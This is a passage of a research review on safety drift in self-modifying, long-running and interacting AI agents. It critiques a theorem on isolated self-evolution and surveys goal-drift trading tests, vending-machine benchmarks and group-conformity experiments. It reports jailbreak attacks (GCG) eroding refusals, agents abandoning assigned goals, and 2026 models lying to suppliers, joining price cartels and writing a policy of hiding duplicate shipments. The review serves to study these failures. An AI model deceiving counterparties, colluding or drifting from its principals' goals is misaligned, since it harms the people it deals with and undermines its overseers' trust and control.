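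Wang and colleagues might reply that a group that rejects updates isn't evolving continuously. The theorem would then apply only to groups that accept every update, which is a narrow class. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a formal model in which an agent proposes several updates and chooses among them, with the option of making none.

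Mutual information also doesn't measure whether behaviour is good. Suppose retraining always switches the group to the opposite rule on deleting files. Every group would then do the opposite of what its developer asked for, but the parameters would still hold the full 1 bit, because anyone who knows about the switch could work out what the developer wanted.

The argument also contains a formal mistake. Wang and colleagues define $\pi^*$ as a fixed distribution, and the mutual information between a fixed quantity and anything else is zero, so the inequality reduces to $0 \le 0$. The file-deletion example avoids this only because the developer's preference is random. The theorem can be repaired in the same way, by putting a probability distribution over the values people might have had. But the result would then describe an average over those possible values, and it wouldn't show that a group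 moves away from the values people actually have.

The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption about unsampled behaviour. Leaving a behaviour out of the sample removes training that would maintain it, but doesn't by itself make the behaviour less likely. In the frequency-copying model, a behaviour falls to zero in the rounds that miss it but rises in other rounds, so its expected probability doesn't change. Wang and colleagues constrain only the rounds that miss it, and even in those rounds their remainder, $r_N$, can cancel the decline. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $r_N$ is 0.0001, a behaviour with probability 0.001 can stay where it is, because 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.001.

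The assumption may still be right for some language models. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even when users don't intend it. But neural networks also generalise, so practice at refusing one sort of harmful request may preserve refusals of another. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the training data.

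The theorem also applies only once there is a gap between the group and the reference system $\pi^*$. Some set of safe behaviours must be common under $\pi^*$ but so rare in the group that samples often miss it. For example, if the reference system shows a behaviour in 1% of outputs and the group trains on 1,000 samples, the group might have to show it in only 0.1%. The proof therefore describes how an existing gap could widen, but does little to explain how a well-trained group would first develop one. This makes the corollary weaker than the headline claim. Under the corollary, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards less safety if training reaches this stage.

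Sampling can also remove unsafe behaviour, since most unsafe outputs are rare in a well-trained model and the same process tends to eliminate them. The net effect could go either way. The worry is losing a safe behaviour that is very important but rarely needed, such as refusing to help with a nerve agent in a group that spends nearly all its time fixing software.

### When divergence and safety disagree

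Even if the divergence grows, the group may be no less safe. Suppose the reference system always refuses a harmful request, using two polite wordings equally often. One group also always refuses, but uses the first wording 99% of the time. Another group complies 20% of the time and uses the two wordings equally often when it refuses.

| Group | Refusal rate | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
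| Both wordings equally often | 100% | 0 |
| First wording 99% of the time | 100% | 1.61 |
| Both wordings equally often, but complies in 20% of cases | 80% | 0.22 |

The repetitive group has about seven times the divergence of the group that helps with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues treat narrower safe behaviour as one of the two routes to lost safety, so their theorem could be true of a group that never does anything harmful. $J_{safe}$ counts only broken safety rules, so it would reflect the decline of the group that helps with harmful requests but wouldn't reflect the other group's repetition.

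### Which groups does the argument cover?

The sampling step describes agents that retrain their weights, but most agents that modify themselves today only edit files. Their behaviour can still get worse, as Shao and colleagues' test of a coding agent shows, but not because repeated retraining has erased something they learned.

Isolation is also a much stricter condition than running unattended. An agent that reads web pages, answers customers' emails or runs software tests receives information from outside, even if nobody reviews its work for a month. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, but the agent may still lose its standards, because much of that information has nothing to do with safety. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a closed community, although Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found 17,000 people behind its 1.5 million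 agents.

### Keeping the original data

A group that does retrain its weights can avoid much of the problem by keeping its old training data. Earlier experiments had mostly replaced the data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added each round's generated data to the original human data, and the models no longer collapsed.

The frequency-copying model shows why. Suppose the original data has 1,000 outputs, one of which contains the rare behaviour, and each round adds 1,000 generated outputs. The original example is in every training set, so the behaviour can't vanish. After 20 rounds it still makes up at least 1 in 21,000 of the training data, and usually more, because some of the generated outputs will contain it too.

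An isolated group can do this, since the data existed before the isolation began. The sampling argument doesn't cover this case, because it applies to a group that trains only on what it has just generated. A group that runs on downloaded weights often won't have the human data that produced them. It could instead save a large set of the original model's answers, including its refusals, and mix those into every round of training. At best, this would preserve the original model's behaviour, including its faults.

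Later papers describe limits to mixing human data with generated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, because the generated share keeps growing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data can prevent collapse, but small fixed proportions appear insufficient, and how much is enough remains an open question. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

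Some of this disagreement may be about terminology. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four different phenomena in the literature, including test error that grows without limit, outputs that collapse onto one or a few types, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. A model can be somewhat worse than its predecessor without any of these escalating uncontrollably.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's data. A mixed group might preserve more variety than a single model, because one member may keep a behaviour that another has lost. It might also spread one member's errors to the rest.

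Agents also seldom train on a random sample of what they produce. They usually keep the attempts that worked, and *SynthSentry* (2026) lists such curation among the things that determine what survives retraining. A group that retrains only on completed tasks drops its refusals from the data in the first round, however large the sample. For real agents, this filtering seems a more likely cause of lost refusals than bad luck in sampling. Chen and colleagues describe a broader version, in which an agent keeps updates because they were useful, without checking whether they are safe in other situations. They call it a possible mechanism of drift from within and don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

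### The experiment on two closed systems

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. Each went through 20 rounds of self-evolution.

One system used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. It followed a design from *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), in which one agent writes questions, another answers them, and the results update both. The other system used memory and followed *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In each round, one agent discussed a topic with all the others, and the system stored a summary of what they said for later use.

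After each round, Wang and colleagues tested the agents on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. An automated attack called GCG searched for extra text that would make the agents comply. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the harmfulness of the answers was rated separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents also took TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model chooses true answers over false ones.

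Both systems got worse on both tests. In the reinforcement-learning system, attacks succeeded more often over time, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and truthfulness fell. The memory system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents repeated and reinforced one another's factual errors when they summarised their conversations.

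The results fit the claim that safety declines, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues describe no repeated runs and no control, such as the same systems with some human data added in each round, or the same model after an equal amount of ordinary training. With 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Noise of that kind can't easily explain a steady rise over 20 rounds, but the rise could still be peculiar to one run.

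The starting harmfulness score of 3.6 means that the model was already giving quite harmful answers under attack. The test therefore measures how easily an attacker can break the agents' remaining resistance. It doesn't show whether an unattended group would do anything harmful without being attacked.

It is also unclear how closed the systems were. The published version of *Dr. Zero*, by Yue and colleagues, relies on a search engine over English Wikipedia for its facts, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the search engine. The system wasn't isolated if they kept it, but removing it would have taken away something the training depends on. When Yue and colleagues removed only the document that the question-writing agent starts from, average accuracy after one round fell from 0.304 to 0.245.

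Twenty rounds is also far more than the design was meant for. Yue and colleagues found that performance usually peaked after two or three rounds, and their larger model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360 in the third. So the Qwen3-8B agents may have been getting worse at everything. Scores on ordinary tasks would have helped distinguish a general decline from a specific loss of safety, but Wang and colleagues don't report any.

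The memory system has a similar problem. The published version of *EvolveR* stores lessons from past work, but it also retrains the model's weights by rewarding it for matching supplied answers, and its agents can search an outside knowledge base. Wang and colleagues don't say clearly which of these parts they kept, so readers can't treat the two systems as a comparison between changing the weights and changing the harness.

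Even a clean result from *Dr. Zero*, the reinforcement-learning system, wouldn't test the theorem's mechanism. The theorem concerns maximum-likelihood training on samples, whereas *Dr. Zero* rewards the answering agent for matching the expected answer. Refusals earn no reward, so training could make the agent more compliant, and this could happen just as easily in a system with plenty of outside data. Less varied behaviour isn't necessarily a bad sign here either. In the smaller model that Yue and colleagues trained, the answering agent's outputs became much less varied early on, while its average accuracy rose from 0.304 to 0.326 over three rounds.

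### Would the proposed remedies work?

Wang and colleagues suggest four kinds of remedy but test none of them:

- A verifier outside the group screens its data before each round of training, using fixed rules or people who review a subset.
- The group compares itself with the original model every so many rounds, and returns to a safe earlier version if it has moved too far.
- The agents generate more varied outputs, or receive a small amount of outside data at intervals.
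- The agents forget some of what they have learned, by weakening their weights slightly, deleting old memories or removing unsafe ones.

Returning to an earlier version is the most promising remedy for an unattended group. The original model contains no new information about human values, so even a completely isolated group could use it. If it works, the group can keep evolving while its safety stays within limits, which is very close to what the theorem rules out.

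Wang and colleagues propose to measure how far the group has moved by its divergence from the original model, but this divergence would also rise if the agents merely became repetitive. A random sample of outputs could also easily miss responses to rare requests. A developer can reduce both problems by writing a fixed set of test requests in advance, including rare and dangerous ones, and scoring whether the agents handle them safely.

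Human review has the same difficulty with rare events. If 10 of 10,000 training examples are harmful and reviewers check a random 2%, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the harmful examples. Fixed rules can screen every example but will miss harm that their authors didn't anticipate.

More varied sampling can make an uncommon behaviour appear more often, but it can't restore one that the model has lost. It also makes unusual unsafe outputs more likely. Outside data can restore a lost behaviour if it includes examples of that behaviour, though the findings on small fixed proportions suggest that occasionally adding a small amount may not be enough. Deleting an agent's oldest memories could do harm, because they may include the rules its owner gave it at the start.

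## Experiments on long-running agents that cannot modify themselves

An agent whose weights and files never change can still drift, because its context grows with every step. Self-modifying agents can drift for the same reason, so any effect of their edits is in addition to this. In the experiments so far, a longer context alone causes little drift. The content of the context matters much more, especially a record of the agent, or another agent, pursuing the wrong goal.

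### A fund manager with two goals

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues made each agent the portfolio manager of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and used tools to buy and sell shares. One group of stocks served the assigned goal and another served a competing goal, in this case profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following, regardless of what it said.

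In one setting, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the competing goal for 30 quarters without telling it to switch. Appeals to help others, such as pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. In another setting, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund had met a target. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the test covered the next ten quarters. A third setting combined the two.

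The first drift score concerns what the agent buys:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the tested agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a baseline run with no pressure and no temporary goal. If $\phi_e$ is 60% and $\phi_b$ is 80%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures what the agent fails to sell after a temporary goal ends. If high-emission stocks still make up 45% of its final portfolio, compared with 5% in the baseline run, that score is 0.4.

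Subtracting the baseline makes it harder to measure the effect of time, because drift that came merely from trading for many quarters would appear in both runs and tend to cancel out. The scores also count movement towards the assigned goal as zero, so noise alone produces a positive average. If $\phi_b - \phi_e$ varied normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

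The four models, all released in 2024, often scored far above that. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents under pressure scored 0.25 to 0.37 if told to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most in the profit case, scoring above 0.9. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift, as did equivalent wording for emissions. The stronger models may therefore have drifted because they treated the plain prompt as leaving room for judgement, not because they lost the goal.

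The temporary goal was a harder test, even though every prompt used the firmer wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero on purchases in 240 runs, and it left a few old holdings unsold only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters, with no outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but became less likely to sell the wrong ones as the temporary phase got longer.

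The researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the runs that combined both settings. Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs, so poor trading probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's drift.

### Is the cause length or imitation?

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were far back in the context. They replaced the whole temporary phase with a message that repeated one token, which kept the context the same length but removed the examples of the agent pursuing profit. Drift fell substantially on nearly every measure.

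They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and the tool results with random text. To do well afterwards, the agent had to stop producing nonsense and start trading. Drift scores were higher when the nonsense had gone on longer. Arike and colleagues attribute this to pattern-matching, meaning that a model continues the pattern of its earlier turns. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations with drift in the original test weren't statistically significant. Copying nonsense may also be a different failure from continuing to buy oil stocks.

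In another test, two models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when Sonnet had carried out the temporary phase, and Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either.

If pattern-matching is the main cause, a long run won't necessarily make an agent worse. An agent that has asked for confirmation 500 times has 500 examples of asking to follow. It is at risk when the right action changes, or when its record contains enough lapses to form a pattern it could follow instead.

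### When a newer model inherits a bad record

*Inherited Goal Drift*, by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, repeats the trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The assigned goal was profit, and the pressure favoured lower emissions. Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model showed zero drift over 30 quarters. The prompt was more explicit than the original, which may have helped. But GPT-4o mini still drifted under it, so the newer models are themselves more resistant.

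Their score uses the agent's current investments, so it can return to zero if the agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B_{\text{system}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the amount invested in stocks that serve the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and 10% in cash scores 0.25.

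The newer models did much worse when they took over a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. Versions that reason at length before acting did better, but Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often recognised the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters when the record contained a 32-quarter temporary goal that GPT-4o mini had failed to abandon.

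In that harder case, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But the agents may have misunderstood the instruction. In the pressure test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully when the prompt spelled out that requirement and struggled when it didn't.

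The problem was also much smaller in a second environment, a hospital emergency room where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Recovery may be easier there because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio.

An agent's own record can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 quarters and let the same model continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually adopted it. An owner who edits a running agent's instructions therefore can't assume the agent will follow the new ones if the old session stays open.

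Testing each agent from a clean start can miss drift in a group that hands work on. A strong model may resist every form of pressure when working alone and still continue the mistakes of the cheaper model that did the first half of the job. A quick test of obedience doesn't identify the vulnerable models either. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its system prompt over a contradictory user message, but among the worst when it took over a drifted agent's work. The size of the risk in practice is uncertain, because the takeover test under pressure used a single drifted record, and agents often receive a short summary of earlier work instead of the full transcript.

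### Does drift settle or accumulate?

For an agent that runs for a month, it matters a great deal whether early drift levels off. Suppose each step adds one unit of drift, and the agent also undoes a fixed fraction of the drift it already has. The total then develops as follows:

| Steps | Undoes 20% per step | Undoes 1% per step | Undoes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 30 |
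| 100 | 5.0 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 1,000 |

Drift accumulates without limit unless something corrects it, and even weak correction makes it level off once each step removes as much drift as it adds. The last two columns are almost the same after eight steps, so a short run can't reliably distinguish weak correction from none. The level at which drift settles may still be unacceptable.

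Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations settles. They measure it as $D_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's predictions for its next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. Both models receive the same conversation. Their model of how the divergence changes from one turn to the next is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

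The term $g_t(D_t)$ is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence $D_t$. The term $\eta_t$ is bounded noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If $g_t$ lowers the divergence when it is high and lets it rise when it is low, the divergence fluctuates around an equilibrium, $D^*$.

The experiments tested three small or medium-sized open models on two tasks. In one, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, including an academic tone, while a user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal in a simulated shop or airline. Divergence didn't grow steadily in either task. In the customer task, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%.

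Dongre and colleagues tested for a pull towards equilibrium by fitting a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and took a negative slope $b$ as evidence of one. The equilibrium is $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4.

A negative slope is weak evidence, though. If the divergence at each turn were independent noise around a fixed level, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and the slope would be −1. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1. Those models may differ from GPT-4.1 by a roughly constant amount from the first turn onwards, rather than drifting and being pulled back.

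Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually produces a negative slope. The fitted slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders is −2.44. Taken literally, this means each deviation is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings would grow instead of settling. Reminders also raised the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

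Measuring drift against a reference model can also miss changes that both models share. If both start to imitate earlier turns in the same way, their behaviour changes but the divergence between them stays flat. *Drift No More?* is good evidence that divergence from a stronger model doesn't have to grow out of control within ten turns, but it provides little evidence about what happens after a thousand.

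### Breakdowns in longer runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) followed agents for much longer. Each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine that had a $2 daily fee. It emailed suppliers, set prices and sent a helper agent to restock the machine. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but in the main experiments the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. The agents could save notes, so by a strict definition they could modify their harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model, wrote long daily summaries but never retrieved them.

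Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. In its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model had runs that broke down, usually because of a small mistake. For example, an agent would assume that an order had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date, when it might come later that day. Its attempt to restock then failed, and it tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. One Sonnet agent declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An o3-mini agent started writing its commands as ordinary text and made no working tool calls for about 1,300 messages.

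These breakdowns had little to do with when the context filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day that happened and the day sales stopped was 0.17. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that received more of their history did worse.

Pattern-matching could still explain why so few agents recovered. The context window holds 30,000 tokens, so an agent's messages about its ruined business soon push out the record of normal trading, leaving the model mostly examples of failure to imitate. Clearing the context in the middle of a breakdown would test this.

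The newest models in *Inherited Goal Drift* date from late 2025, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers models from mid and late 2026. It extends the task in the company's original benchmark to a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The table combines the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with scores from the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

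| Model | Average bank balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

The scores aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the task and the scoring have changed. But Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, so long runs no longer lead the best agents to collapse, at least on this task. The agents still have plenty of room to improve, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

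A final balance can also hide changes during the year. An agent might grow more careless about refunds every month and still make more money. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, examines how performance changes over time and with the size of the operation.

### Lost competence or changed goals?

The breakdowns of 2025 look mostly like lost competence. They usually started with a false belief about a delivery, and at least one agent recovered after correcting that belief. This agent, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, had given up on its business but resumed selling when it noticed from an email's date that its goods had arrived only after it tried to restock. If its goal had changed, learning this probably wouldn't have sent it back to work. The Sonnet agent that contacted the FBI is a less clear case because it refused to continue, but its stated reason was that the business no longer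 existed.

The 2026 models run the business competently but often dishonestly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21%, then told a new supplier that the lower figures were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. The system prompt tells agents that only their bank balance counts, and the lies served that goal, so they aren't evidence of goal drift.

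The timing doesn't suggest drift either. Besides the example above from day 200 of one run, Andon Labs describes Opus 5.5 inventing a supplier's prices on day 6 of another. A habit that appears in the first week doesn't need months of accumulated context to develop. To detect drift, researchers would have to compare the number of lies per supplier email early and late in the year, over several runs.

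A case involving Claude Opus 5 comes closer to drift. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar coordination. If such lapses became more common as runs went on, the agent would be drifting away from legal limits, even though its goal of making money stayed the same. $J_{safe}$ would fall if the safety rules included those limits. But Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents, so a general willingness to collude explains the sequence about as well as drift does.

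Grok 4.7 also wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, which moved the practice from the context into the harness.

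## Experiments on interacting groups of agents

An agent working alone gets most of its context from its own earlier steps. In a group, other agents write much of that context, so one agent can continue another's mistake or habit. To measure the effect of interaction, researchers have to compare a group with the same agents working separately, and few experiments make this comparison. In existing experiments, groups often settle quickly into behaviour that a test of one fresh agent wouldn't predict. Most of these experiments are short and involve low-stakes choices, so they are weak evidence about whether safety declines over weeks.

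### Conventions that no agent started with

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner, but no instruction to settle on one letter as a group.

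The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all released in 2023 or 2024. With every model except Llama 2, the oldest, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. In a version with only two letters, agents repeated a letter 99.4% of the time right after it worked and dropped it 97.3% of the time right after it failed. A letter that is slightly more common by chance succeeds more often, so more agents keep it and it becomes even more common.

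Some letters won far more often than others over many runs, though each would have won about equally often if the agents had treated all letters alike. This happened even with Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had shown no significant preference among the ten letters when their memory was empty. The two-letter version helps explain why. After one history of two failures, a model chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be equal for an unbiased model.

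So the group's bias came from its members, but it appeared only once they had some history. A safety test that starts every agent in a fresh session could miss this kind of bias. Testers could give a single agent invented histories, but they couldn't try them all, because five interactions between two players choosing from ten letters can go in 10 billion ways.

A convention that nobody intended counts as drift, but this drift stopped once the agents agreed on a letter, which they then kept indefinitely. The convention exists only in the agents' context, so clearing every agent's memory at once would remove it.

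Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter. When there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The number needed depended on the letter, since a small minority could overturn a convention that the model only weakly favoured.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

Agents may converge even when they gain nothing by agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) assigned one meaningless option to half the agents and another to the rest. The simulation then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of every other agent's option, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt asked them to agree.

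The study covered ten Claude, GPT and Llama models released in 2023 and 2024. For nine of them, the probability of choosing the first option roughly followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

Here $m$ is the share of the group that supports the first option minus the share that supports the second. The number $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 55% of the group supports an option, then $m$ is 0.1, and an agent chooses that option with these probabilities:

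| Majority force | Chance of choosing the 55% option |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 59.9% |
| 3.75 | 67.9% |

When the majority force is below 1, the updated agents support the leading option less than the group did before, so its lead shrinks. Above 1, a small lead tends to grow. Complete agreement in a group of $N$ agents requires a majority force of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required force rises with group size because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one agent that picks the other option by chance.

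In 20 simulations per model, each with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this tendency was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they examined. They ran the GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000 only once.

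It isn't clear why large groups fail to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents recognised a strong majority, such as 75% to 25%, in lists of any length, while weak majorities became harder to detect in longer lists. It concludes that the limit is perceptual. However, De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in simple counting when they varied the model or the length of the list, and they link the effect to the social wording of the prompt. If perception is the cause, giving agents a tool that counts votes might remove the limit.

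*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a ScienceAlert article, quotes De Marzo as saying that groups of individually aligned agents can become collectively misaligned through conformity alone. The experiment doesn't establish this, because neither option was harmful. What the options are also seems to matter. When they were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. A model with a strong trained tendency to refuse harmful requests might likewise resist a majority that complies. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with one safe and one unsafe option and varying how many agents start with each.

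### Retelling and selection over generations

Agents also influence one another when one builds on what another has written. In the 2024 paper *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Jérémy Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of 50 model calls. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers used GPT, Llama and Mistral models and tracked properties such as toxicity, positivity and length.

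Texts that started out very different often ended up alike. Perez and colleagues measured this by fitting a line that relates a property's value at the end of the chains to its value at the start. For example, if the final value is 2 plus 0.2 times the starting value, a text that starts at 10 ends at 4, one that starts at 0 ends at 2, and one that starts at 2.5 stays at 2.5. The value 2.5 is an attractor, and a flatter line means a stronger attractor. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and toxicity had a stronger attractor than length.

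Repeated retelling therefore moves a text towards what the model tends to write anyway. Agents may distort an owner's unusual instruction more than a conventional one, because each agent that summarises it is likely to make it more typical. However, the chains contained stories and other short texts, and no agent had to act on them.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, also from 2024. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give up some of its resources so that another received twice that amount. The group does best if everyone gives generously, but each agent saves resources by giving nothing. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after seeing those of the survivors. The experiment ran for ten generations.

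Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became substantially more cooperative on average and finished with more resources than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than GPT-4o groups. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Selection for wealth can therefore favour generosity, which is evidence that competition between agents doesn't have to make them selfish. The outcome depends on the rules, which here let agents see how a recipient had treated others and withhold help from selfish ones.

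The experiment combines selection of survivors with imperfect transmission of strategies, which are modified in the new agents. A comparison group with randomly chosen survivors would help show how much each contributes.

### Copies of the same model

Groups often consist of copies of one model, whose shared tendencies can reinforce one another. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies that were given no task. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then usually moved to gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended with emoji or near silence. In automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

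Separate conversations kept ending in the same place, so this is a clear case of change in a consistent direction. A likely explanation is that each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth, and nothing prompts either one to change the subject. If so, pairing Claude with a model that has different habits should weaken the effect. There is no evidence that these conversations changed what Claude did in later sessions.

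Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports other kinds of convergence in recent Claude models. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. When a swarm of agents had to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a program that renders realistic images, although they could have consulted one another. In another test, agents competing for a limited system sent so many requests that it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

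Interaction didn't cause all of this. The agents that chose the same branch name would probably have done so without interacting, because they had the same model and nearly the same context. Shared tendencies can still make a group fail in a way that one agent can't. Hundreds of agents requesting a resource too often at the same time can disable a system, even if one agent doing so would only be a nuisance.

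Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of interaction. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and together these pointed to the better option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36%. Dividing the information among a group lowered accuracy even though the agents were free to share it. This drop was immediate, and the experiment didn't test whether it grows over time.

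### Three agents with incompatible instructions

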